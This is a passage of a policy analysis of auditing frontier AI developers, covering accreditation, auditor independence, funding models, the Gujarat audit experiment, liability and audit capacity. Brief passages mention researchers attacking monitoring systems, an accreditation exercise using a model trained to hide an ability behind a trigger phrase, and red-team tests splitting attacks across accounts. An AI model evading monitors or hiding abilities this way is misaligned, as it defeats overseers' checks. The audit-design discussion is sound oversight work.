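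Under this scheme, Larkfield's lead auditor might hold the foundation qualification and hire one colleague with a capability endorsement and another with a biosecurity endorsement. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues also want to give academic researchers supplementary training, since many already have the technical skills and would benefit from the income.

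The programme does not specify who would stop a qualified auditor from doing poor work. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving this role to an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

#### What the PCAOB does

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, American accountants had largely supervised themselves. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board and must approve its standards. Fees from public companies and brokers pay for most of its work.

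A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed on an American stock exchange. The PCAOB sets the standards for those audits and inspects firms to see whether they follow them. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. The inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the staff. If they find serious misconduct, the board can fine a firm, revoke its registration or bar individuals.

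Registration doesn't guarantee good audits. In 2023 the inspectors found that in nearly half of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors don't choose audits purely at random, so the figure probably overstates the problem across the profession. But without inspections, investors would have known much less about the problem.

#### An equivalent for AI

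An oversight body for AI auditors could ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat part of an audit. If one auditor reported that Larkfield had substantially complied and the other found two material deviations in the same records, the body would know there was a problem with an auditor or the criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest using repeat audits to measure how often auditors agree. They also want several governments to share the power to appoint and remove the body's board members, and want many of those members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

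Inspecting frontier audits would require much the same skills as performing them, so the oversight body would compete for staff with the auditors it inspects and with the AI companies. Brundage and colleagues favour a private body partly because it could pay more than the government does. But if an evaluator left METR to become an inspector, there would be one fewer person to do audits.

The PCAOB also began overseeing a profession that already had standards, licences and thousands of trained people. A new AI oversight body would have to help build all three. Brundage and colleagues accept that this work may take years, and suggest that independent watchdogs meanwhile publish assessments of the number and quality of audits.

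### Licensed verification organisations

Under the Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors directly, as "independent verification organizations". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Center would set their qualifications, review their results and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year. The auditor would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's framework was adequate, which an Illinois auditor does not do.

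The two members introduced a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch* that an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours under the bill to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. An auditor with that duty would have to recognise such a risk, so licensing would have to test technical skill as well as audit method.

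The Center would need much more money to do the licensing well. Sexton, who wrote the memo for the think tank Third Way, puts its budget at $15 million and argues for at least $100 million a year. He also warns that auditors paid by developers could become rubber stamps. Anthropic has proposed a less definite version, in which the government would publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and help fund new evaluators.

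### What California enacted

California has gone further than Congress. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate verification organisations. Neither bill requires developers to be audited.

#### The register

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

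An auditor registers in California by giving its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor does not have to pass an examination or have minimum experience. The register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

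The law regulates how auditors work more strictly than who can become one. An audit team must collectively have the skills the job needs, including any specialised expertise. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and state in each report what they could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. The agency may also adopt further standards, including for competence, so the requirements for registration could become stricter later.

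Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as satisfying its rules on competence and independence if they follow their own professional standards. This appears to cover any extra competence standards the agency adopts, so California could create a demanding test of technical skill that METR would have to pass and KPMG would not. Accountants' own rules do require them to be competent for each job, but the accountancy board would decide whether they had broken those rules.

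According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill had auditors enrolling from January 2027. That was a year before the first Illinois audits can begin, but the register now doesn't have to open until a year after they can begin.

An audit that covers only Illinois law probably doesn't need a California registration, because the California law requires auditors to list the *California* laws they work under. If Larkfield wanted one report on its compliance with both states' rules, its auditor would probably have to register in California from 2029.

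#### The standards commission that disappeared

SB 813 changed much more on its way through the legislature. Under an earlier version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. In lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators dropped that idea. The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that they then proposed a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, and dropped that too.

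The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and more advanced standards for developers that wanted to go beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for everything from healthcare to cybersecurity. This was a reasonable criticism of a commission meant to cover all of AI, but it would have applied less to one limited to frontier models.

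According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the enacted law requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating verification organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. Applicants must also describe the metrics and methods they propose to use. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will advise on standards.

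A designation would be closer to accreditation than an entry in the register, because the state would have judged the organisation's expertise. It could be useful in Illinois, where an auditor must have "demonstrated competence". But the criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the California law sets no date for the first designation, so auditors who start work in early 2028 probably won't have one.

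#### The industry's objection to both bills

Some of the groups that complain about unqualified auditors also opposed these bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 in which the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wrote that proper certification might matter even more than whether an auditor was a third party.

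This is more consistent than it looks, because the groups wanted auditors with proven expertise and clear standards to follow, and a register with no entrance test provides neither. The register does provide some of the accountability they asked for, since auditors can be reported for misconduct and removed. The Business Software Alliance worried instead that California would set up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

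In 2025, however, the Alliance told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was concerned by "any legislation" to create auditing regimes for private-sector AI, and recommended impact assessments instead. Critics who share this view may not support a mandate even after auditors have qualified.

### The British roadmap

The UK government chose to start with individual professionals. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying or registering them the most promising of three options. The other two were certifying the methods they use and accrediting the firms that employ them.

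The department planned to bring together a group from industry, professional bodies and elsewhere to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurance work requires. The group would also consider what information assurers need from the companies they examine. The government set aside £11 million for a fund to develop new assurance methods.

This order makes sense if the methods are changing quickly, because an ethical code goes out of date more slowly than a test of dangerous abilities. It also means that developers will not soon be able to use the roadmap to decide which firm to hire. The roadmap covers AI assurance in general, so a professional could eventually qualify under it without specialising in frontier models.

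### Whether accreditation could come too early

The White House accord contains no accreditation rules, which Desai calls a critical gap. She wants the companies that signed the accord to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors and on independent reviews of their quality, with accreditation "where appropriate". Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would bring it business and keep out some of its competitors. Anyone can confirm the gap by reading the accord, but Schellman's commercial interest is a reason to be careful about letting existing accredited firms define the qualifications.

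Accreditation, like a detailed standard, could preserve bad methods. Accredited auditors would have little reason to replace an approved test that no longer distinguished between models, because following the approved method would protect them from criticism. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend keeping the goals of auditing fixed while the practices evolve.

Formal requirements for auditors could also disadvantage small research groups. Some of the most revealing outside work at AI companies has come from METR and Redwood Research, whose staff found weaknesses in monitoring systems by attacking them. A rule that only accredited firms could examine a developer's controls might have excluded these researchers while admitting a certifier with no experience of frontier models. California's register could apply to such work from 2029 if a developer commissioned it to check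 controls that state law requires. Registration should be cheap, since the fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the system, but a three-person group would still have to write procedures and store its evidence for a decade.

These are strong arguments against accrediting particular tests now, or making accreditation a condition of all outside work. They are much weaker against rules on evidence, competence and misconduct, which don't commit anyone to a method. They also have little force against the Illinois law, which requires no accreditation. Under that law, a small evaluator can work as a subcontractor to an accounting firm, or lead the audit itself if it can show it is competent.

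In the meantime, auditors can publish enough about their work for others to judge it. In a 2024 report quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that evaluators without agreed standards "show their work". It also said that certification of auditors might eventually be necessary. California takes the same approach by requiring auditors to file a standard operating procedure, though they may redact trade secrets.

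Accreditors could also test auditors' results without prescribing their methods. Medical laboratories already take similar tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the examiner knows. To test model evaluators, an examiner could train a model to hide a harmless ability unless the user types a certain phrase, then see which candidates discover the ability. To test people who check records, the examiner could invent a company with forty releases and backdate three of its safety tests. A three-person research group could pass either exercise even if a large accredited firm failed it.

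## Independence and who pays the auditor

An exam that includes backdated records can test whether auditors are able to spot a problem, but not whether they would report it to a client who was paying them and might hire them again next year.

Accountants consider an auditor independent *in fact* if only the evidence influences the conclusion, and independent *in appearance* if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would have no reason to suspect otherwise. An auditor can have one without the other. Someone whose husband owns shares in Larkfield might still judge it honestly, while a colleague with no ties to the company might go easy on the chief risk officer because she likes him. Most rules deal with appearance because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind.

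### Money, access and jobs

An auditor can depend on a developer for fees, access or a future job, and a rule that addresses one often doesn't address the others.

Fees are the familiar threat to an auditor's independence. If Larkfield provides 40 percent of its auditor's income, the partner in charge knows that a critical report might lose the firm that income.

Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the developer's permission to examine its models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators must stay on good terms with a developer to get access to its future models, which may put them under unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise the relationship. Illinois reduces this pressure by giving the auditor a right to see the relevant materials. But only the auditor Larkfield has hired that year has this right, and Larkfield can hire a different one next time.

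The prospect of a job is harder to regulate, because an evaluator can expect an offer later without the developer making one during the audit. People who combine technical and governance knowledge often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Illinois has no such rule for AI auditors. A long cooling-off period would also exclude some of the people best able to audit Larkfield, since many of those who understand its systems used to work there.

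### How the leading evaluators are funded

Evaluators generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some of the best-known evaluators refuse developers' money.

METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but it has free use of their models ("significant free tokens") for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its published policy commits it to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

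METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing and work on standards for it, has a looser funding policy than METR. It accepts model credits but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It also accepts donations from those developers' current and former employees below executive level, and from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI.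 This matters less than it would at METR because AVERI does not perform audits.

The UK institute receives about £66 million a year in public funding and doesn't depend on clients or donors, but it still relies on developers to let it test unreleased models.

### The Illinois rule on hard cases

The Illinois ban on financial interests clearly covers shares and loans, and its ban on results-based pay covers a bonus for a clean report. But many of the ties between evaluators and developers fall under neither ban.

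Suppose Larkfield gives an evaluator $2 million in free credits to use its models. If the evaluator spends them all on testing those models for the audit, the credits resemble the desk and network login that an accountant gets at a client's office. But if it spends most of them on its other research, they are a gift that Larkfield could stop. A court probably wouldn't call either a financial interest, because the evaluator gains nothing when Larkfield's profits rise. Cutting off the credits after a bad report might break the rule on payment, but Larkfield could say it was ending the programme for everyone. Larkfield could remove most of the problem by agreeing the amount in advance and continuing the credits for a fixed period whatever the report says.

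Consulting for the audited company is more dangerous. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed within a year. A rule like the Illinois one could have allowed this arrangement, because the conflict of interest did not depend on Andersen owning Enron shares or earning a bonus for a clean opinion.

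After Enron, Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the clients they audit. Illinois has no equivalent rule for AI, so an accounting firm could design Larkfield's internal controls in March and audit them in November. Desai describes a similar case in which an evaluator's objectivity would deserve scrutiny, and wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work. Illinois requires disclosure of the audit staff's conflicts only in the final report, when it is too late to choose another auditor.

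An accounting firm may also be an AI developer's customer. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give more than 470,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. American rules for financial auditors generally let a firm buy a client's products on ordinary terms but not go into business with it. The same rule seems sensible for AI audits. A firm that earns commission by selling Larkfield's model to its own clients has much more to lose by criticising it than a firm that pays the list price to use it, though retraining staff on a rival's model would be inconvenient.

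A specialist that gets half its income from each of two clients may be in a worse position than the accounting firm, because losing either client could close it. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years running, and normally requires the firm to resign if this continues for five years. To stay under 15 percent, a firm that only did frontier audits would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and there may not be many more developers than that for all the auditors to share. Strict limits on each client's share of fees would therefore favour large firms with other business. However, a small share does not guarantee independence, as the Enron case shows. Enron provided less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue.

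Finally, a donor who owns Larkfield shares might supply 40 percent of a nonprofit reviewer's budget. The reviewer probably satisfies the Illinois rule because it owns no Larkfield shares and takes no money from the company, even though a damaging report would make its donor poorer. A real reviewer, METR, has supporters who include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. A ban on all such donors would be hard to apply, since anyone with a pension fund may own a little of a large technology company. A reviewer could instead publish the names of its large donors and their holdings in developers, and limit each donor to a modest share of its budget.

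### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment affects what auditors report comes from an experiment involving factories in India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure pollution in the air and water. On paper the system was fairly strict:

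- Auditors needed relevant degrees and fresh certification from the regulator every two years.
- No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.
- An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

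#### What the researchers changed

The researchers worked with the state regulator and studied 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
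3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges secretly re-checked a sample of those plants too.

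#### What happened

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the re-checks found that only 41 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73 percent falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

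The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest firms. But some false reporting continued, and auditors under the new system still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a cut that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's focus on punishing extreme violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to clean up.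 The regulator threatened or ordered closure or disconnection in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was less than half the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting accurately.

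In 2015, Gujarat adopted much of the system statewide. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require a second check of the auditors' work.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market where the audited company hires them, but they caution that their results may not hold in other industries. The old Gujarat system is still an uncomfortable precedent for Illinois because it produced false reports on a large scale despite certification and compulsory rotation, neither of which Illinois requires. The Illinois ban on results-based pay would at least have outlawed the crudest deals, in which a plant paid for a report with an agreed result.

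There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent data, and METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest that some are willing to annoy a developer. Better incentives would therefore improve AI audits less, at least until a mandate attracts firms that mainly want the fees.

Gujarat's auditors also measured something that a second team could measure again and compare with a numerical limit set by law. Part of an Illinois audit could be checked in a similar way. A second auditor could take a random fifth of the safety tests that the first auditor marked as completed on time and look for the original logs. Re-checking a judgement that Larkfield's public statements were not misleading would be much less conclusive, because two honest auditors might disagree. Paying a bonus for agreement on such questions would be a mistake, because auditors would learn to guess what the second team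 was likely to write.

Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could take. If a state had only three qualified frontier auditors, Larkfield could guess fairly often which one it would be assigned. Frontier developers are also harder for auditors to get to know than dye works. Duflo and colleagues suggest making assignments longer than a year when auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client.

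The effect of an audit also depends on the penalty behind it. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the study. A fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter a large AI developer, so more truthful audits might not change its behaviour as much as in Gujarat. Publicity could make up some of the difference, because Illinois developers must publish the report.

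Of the four changes, re-checks look the easiest to copy while auditors are scarce. They don't require a new payment system, and each takes much less work than a full audit. Under the Illinois Act, auditors' working papers that reach the state are exempt from public-records requests, so officials could examine them without exposing Larkfield's secrets. But the Act doesn't explicitly let officials demand the papers, so legislators would probably have to add that power.

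Reputation might make some of this unnecessary, since an auditor known for honesty should be able to charge more. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Pande, 2013), a companion study of the Gujarat market, gives this idea only qualified support. The better auditors seemed to earn more, both as auditors and as consultants, though the estimates were imprecise. Their clients also incurred fewer costly penalties, and Pande suggests that these auditors used their reputations to shield selected clients from the regulator. A respected AI evaluator could similarly be strict with most developers and use its reputation to protect one.

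### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the audited company but don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence from outside Gujarat.

Under a pooled levy, all developers would pay into a fund that hires the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be about $10 million for a company spending $19 billion and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choosing and paying the assessors. The auditor's income would then no longer depend on Larkfield's satisfaction, and small developers would pay little. However, Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being audited, to start the fund. The fund would also be almost the only buyer of frontier audits, so an evaluator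 that annoyed the people running it might have to close, whereas today an evaluator that annoys one developer can work for another.

If a regulator assigned the auditor, Larkfield could still pay for the audit but could not choose the firm. This is probably the strongest protection against shopping around for a lenient auditor, but it can become a formality when there are few auditors. Suppose four firms are qualified, Larkfield has bought consulting from two of them, and a third is fully booked. The regulator then has to choose the fourth every year, and that firm's staff know it. A regulator might also assign a cybersecurity specialist to a developer whose models mainly pose biological risks.

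A less ambitious version would let Larkfield pick its auditor but not easily dismiss it. The appointment could last three years at a fee fixed at the start, and only the state could end it early. The auditor would have less reason to worry about next year's contract, and wouldn't have to learn about a new company every year. If Larkfield could renew the appointment, the auditor would still have a reason to please it in the third year.

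Insurers could pay for audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies. According to Kahn, Brundage says that insurers are already moving quickly on AI. But an insurer only has a financial reason to care about the losses it has agreed to cover. If Larkfield's policy pays out at most $500 million, it makes no financial difference to the insurer whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI's potentially global risks make insurance difficult, and argue that it would need strong liability laws to work. Insurers might also exclude the worst risks from their policies, and then nobody would pay to have those risks audited.

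Public funding removes the auditor's commercial tie to the company it audits but creates a political one. A government that is trying to attract AI companies, or buying their models for its army, may not welcome a damning report. A public audit office would also compete with existing evaluators for scarce experts, as would an overseer of auditors.

Under any of these arrangements, auditors could still hope for a job at Larkfield. Only public funding combined with a legal right of entry would let them work without Larkfield's money or permission.

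### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Fear of being sued gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but also to write vaguely or refuse the work. In Illinois, auditors' liability comes from general law. Larkfield could sue its auditor for breach of contract or negligence. Investors who relied on a clean report, or people harmed by a model, would usually find it harder to sue, because American courts limit negligence claims against auditors by non-clients.

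That protection may be uneven. Illinois's accounting statute shields licensed accountants from most such claims unless they committed fraud or knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. If the statute covers AI audits, it would protect KPMG but not a nonprofit evaluator without an accounting licence. The nonprofit would also find it harder to survive a lawsuit, since a small research group could pay for only a tiny fraction of the damage from a catastrophe.

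A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that people who meet certain conditions won't face particular claims or penalties. Brundage and colleagues want targeted safe harbours for good-faith auditing and safety research, available only to auditors who follow established best practices.

The case for a safe harbour is clearest for testing that breaks a developer's rules. To find out whether Larkfield would notice a cyberattack split into harmless-looking requests across ten accounts, a tester has to open ten accounts and behave like an attacker, which the terms of use probably forbid. Asking first might spoil the test, because Larkfield could give the tester special treatment. A hired auditor's contract can permit surprise tests, but an uninvited researcher has no such contract and, without a safe harbour, might lose access or face legal threats from Larkfield. A real attacker could claim to be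 a researcher, but that claim would be easy to check if researchers registered their tests in advance with a neutral body that told Larkfield only afterwards.

Protecting auditors from lawsuits over mistaken conclusions is harder to justify. If Larkfield's auditor is immune and negligently misses a serious breach, and Larkfield cites the clean audit in its defense, the victims may be unable to recover anything from either. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap. Complete immunity would also let careless auditors undercut careful ones on price without having to pay for their errors.

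A reasonable compromise would be to cap auditors' liability for ordinary negligence but not for recklessness or fraud. A small evaluator could then buy insurance up to the cap, but would still lose money by doing bad work. The audit report should not give the developer immunity. Legislators who want a lower cap to attract more auditors could require random re-checks in return, so that a careless auditor with little to fear from a court would still risk being caught.

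## How many audits the existing auditors could perform

A law meant to attract more auditors should be based on how many there are now. In the capacity condition, a mandate requires *N* × *f* audits a year and qualified auditors can complete *K*. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to report on *K* at least every quarter, because asking auditors for more than they can do properly encourages corner-cutting. Without such reports, anyone estimating *K* has to start from staff lists, budgets and job adverts, and has to count people who can test frontier models separately from people who can audit controls, because testers are much scarcer.

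### People who can test frontier models

METR lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, in addition to its leadership and policy teams. Its annual budget is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, records $17 million from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative, in October 2024, but METR has many other donors. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it was still looking for money for all three of its main lines of work.

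METR published at least nine reviews, tests and investigations of frontier developers' work in 2026, six of which concerned only Anthropic. Its pilot Frontier Risk Report is the closest thing so far to a yearly round of audits. For it, METR tested internal models from four developers and wrote each a private report as well as the public one. So an organisation of METR's size can assess four developers at about the same time, at least for one type of risk.

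Apollo Research had about 20 people in early 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. It ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. It advertised an evaluation engineer job with a new round of tests every couple of weeks, which could mean 26 rounds a year, but each round is a much smaller job than an audit. In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research (2026) announced an office in Washington and more hiring for late 2026. Some of the new staff will work on policy. Apollo has also set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). A developer that bought the software would need a different auditor.

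The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure of roughly 100 employees in all, who have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. But the institute works for the British government and does not sell audits.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has far less money. Burke (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The $15 million that Sexton cited includes part of a two-year loan, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs the Center about $350,000 a year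 with overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 of them and leave nothing for computing power. IFP thinks the Center needs $26 million for a minimal service and $84 million to carry out all its duties under the administration's AI plan.

The Center had evaluated models more than 40 times by June 2026, when officials told it to stop publishing the results, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The ban may not cover everything, because NIST, the Center's parent body, has since posted about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. Developers still submit models for testing. An Illinois auditor could save weeks by relying on the Center's tests of Larkfield's model, but not if the results stay secret.

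The Center has also lost staff and has no permanent director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

METR and Apollo therefore have about 45 people between them who could test models for an audit. The total would be higher with Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, but they are left out for lack of figures on their staff, budgets and engagements. AVERI is not counted because it does not perform audits.

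### People who can audit controls

Deloitte alone has more than 470,000 employees, though most of them do not perform audits. The Big Four examine the internal controls of most large American listed companies every year, and certification firms such as Schellman do similar work on security. The number of these people who have worked inside a frontier developer is also unknown, but it is probably small. They would have to learn how a company like Larkfield trains, tests and releases models before they could tell which records should exist.

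The White House accord may soon show which firms want to do audits. In early December, neither Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) nor Stan named an auditor that any of the six companies had hired. Anthropic was already working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture before the White House set its deadline, and might name one of them as its auditor.

### Developers that would need an audit

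Nobody has an official list of the developers that meet both Illinois thresholds, and the state will not have one until companies begin filing disclosure statements in 2027. The companies' size and products allow a rough guess:

- Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, almost certainly meet both tests.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have far more than $500 million in revenue, but it is less clear that each has trained a model of its own with more than 10^26 operations.
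- Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent raise the same doubt about computing, and Illinois might struggle to enforce a penalty against a company in China.

The Chinese companies belong on the list because the law covers any developer whose models are available to users in Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That gives a range of five to eleven companies, and ten is a convenient number for planning. A startup with fast-growing revenue could raise the count.

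The number of models is expected to grow much faster. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that only a handful exceeded 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many will come from the same few companies. Illinois requires one audit a year from each developer, however many models the developer has, so Illinois's *N* could stay near ten while the number of models rises sevenfold between 2027 and 2030. Each audit would get bigger, though, because the auditor has to consider all of the developer's frontier models.

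### The cost in money and in people

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit, the limited kind, costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit around $1 million or more. At those prices, auditing ten developers once a year would cost $3 million to $6 million at AAL-1 and around $10 million or more at AAL-2. If each developer released five models a year and every release needed its own AAL-1 audit, the fifty audits would cost $15 million to $30 million.

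Money is not the main obstacle, since even $30 million is less than half of what Britain spends on its institute each year. Even with the fees covered, auditors could still have too few staff to do the audits.

IFP's figure of $350,000 per person per year is about $29,000 a month. At that rate, the price of an AAL-1 audit pays for 10 to 21 person-months of work, and the price of an AAL-2 audit pays for at least 34. The 45 technical people at METR and Apollo could supply 540 person-months a year if they worked only on audits and took no holidays.

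| Audits in a year | Price | Person-months | Share of METR's and Apollo's technical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers at AAL-1 | $3–6 million | 100–210 | 19–38% |
| Ten developers at AAL-2 | At least $10 million | At least 340 | At least 64% |
| Fifty releases at AAL-1 | $15–30 million | 510–1,030 | 95–190% |

The two organisations could probably perform ten AAL-1 audits without abandoning their research. Ten AAL-2 audits would take most of their time. Fifty release audits would take nearly all of their time at the lowest estimate of time per audit, and almost twice the time they have at the highest.

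These percentages assume that model testers do all the work, but most of an Illinois audit consists of reading records, interviewing staff and assessing controls, which ordinary auditors could do. If testers did a quarter of the work and ordinary auditors did the rest, ten audits of AAL-2 size would need about 86 person-months from testers, or 16 percent of METR's and Apollo's technical time. The remaining 257 person-months would occupy about 21 ordinary auditors for a year, which any of the Big Four could supply.

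### The assumptions that change the answer

Audit capacity can be written as

*K* = 12 × *S* × *u* / (*m* × *q*),

where *S* is the number of testers, *u* is the share of their time they can spend on audits, *m* is the person-months each audit takes, and *q* is the share of the audit that only testers can do. This treats ordinary auditors as unlimited, which is close enough at this scale.

If 45 testers spend a third of their time on audits and each audit takes 34 person-months, they can complete five audits a year when they do all of the work (*q* = 1). They can complete 21 if they do a quarter of it (*q* = 0.25). They can audit ten developers a year as long as they do no more than about half of the work.

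There are probably enough auditors for Illinois compliance audits but too few, as the critics claim, for a mandate to examine every model thoroughly. Bos's "non-existent" is an exaggeration in either case. However, both *u* and *q* are guesses, and nobody has yet performed a complete audit from which to measure *q*.

The count of testers may be too high. Illinois expects developers to hire their auditors, and METR, which has not accepted funding from AI companies, might refuse to be paid by them. Without METR, Apollo's 20 people could support nine audits on the same assumptions, one too few for ten developers. METR could work unpaid, as it has so far, but its donors would then be subsidising some of the world's richest companies. A pooled levy might solve this, if METR thought the fund kept it independent enough of the developers.

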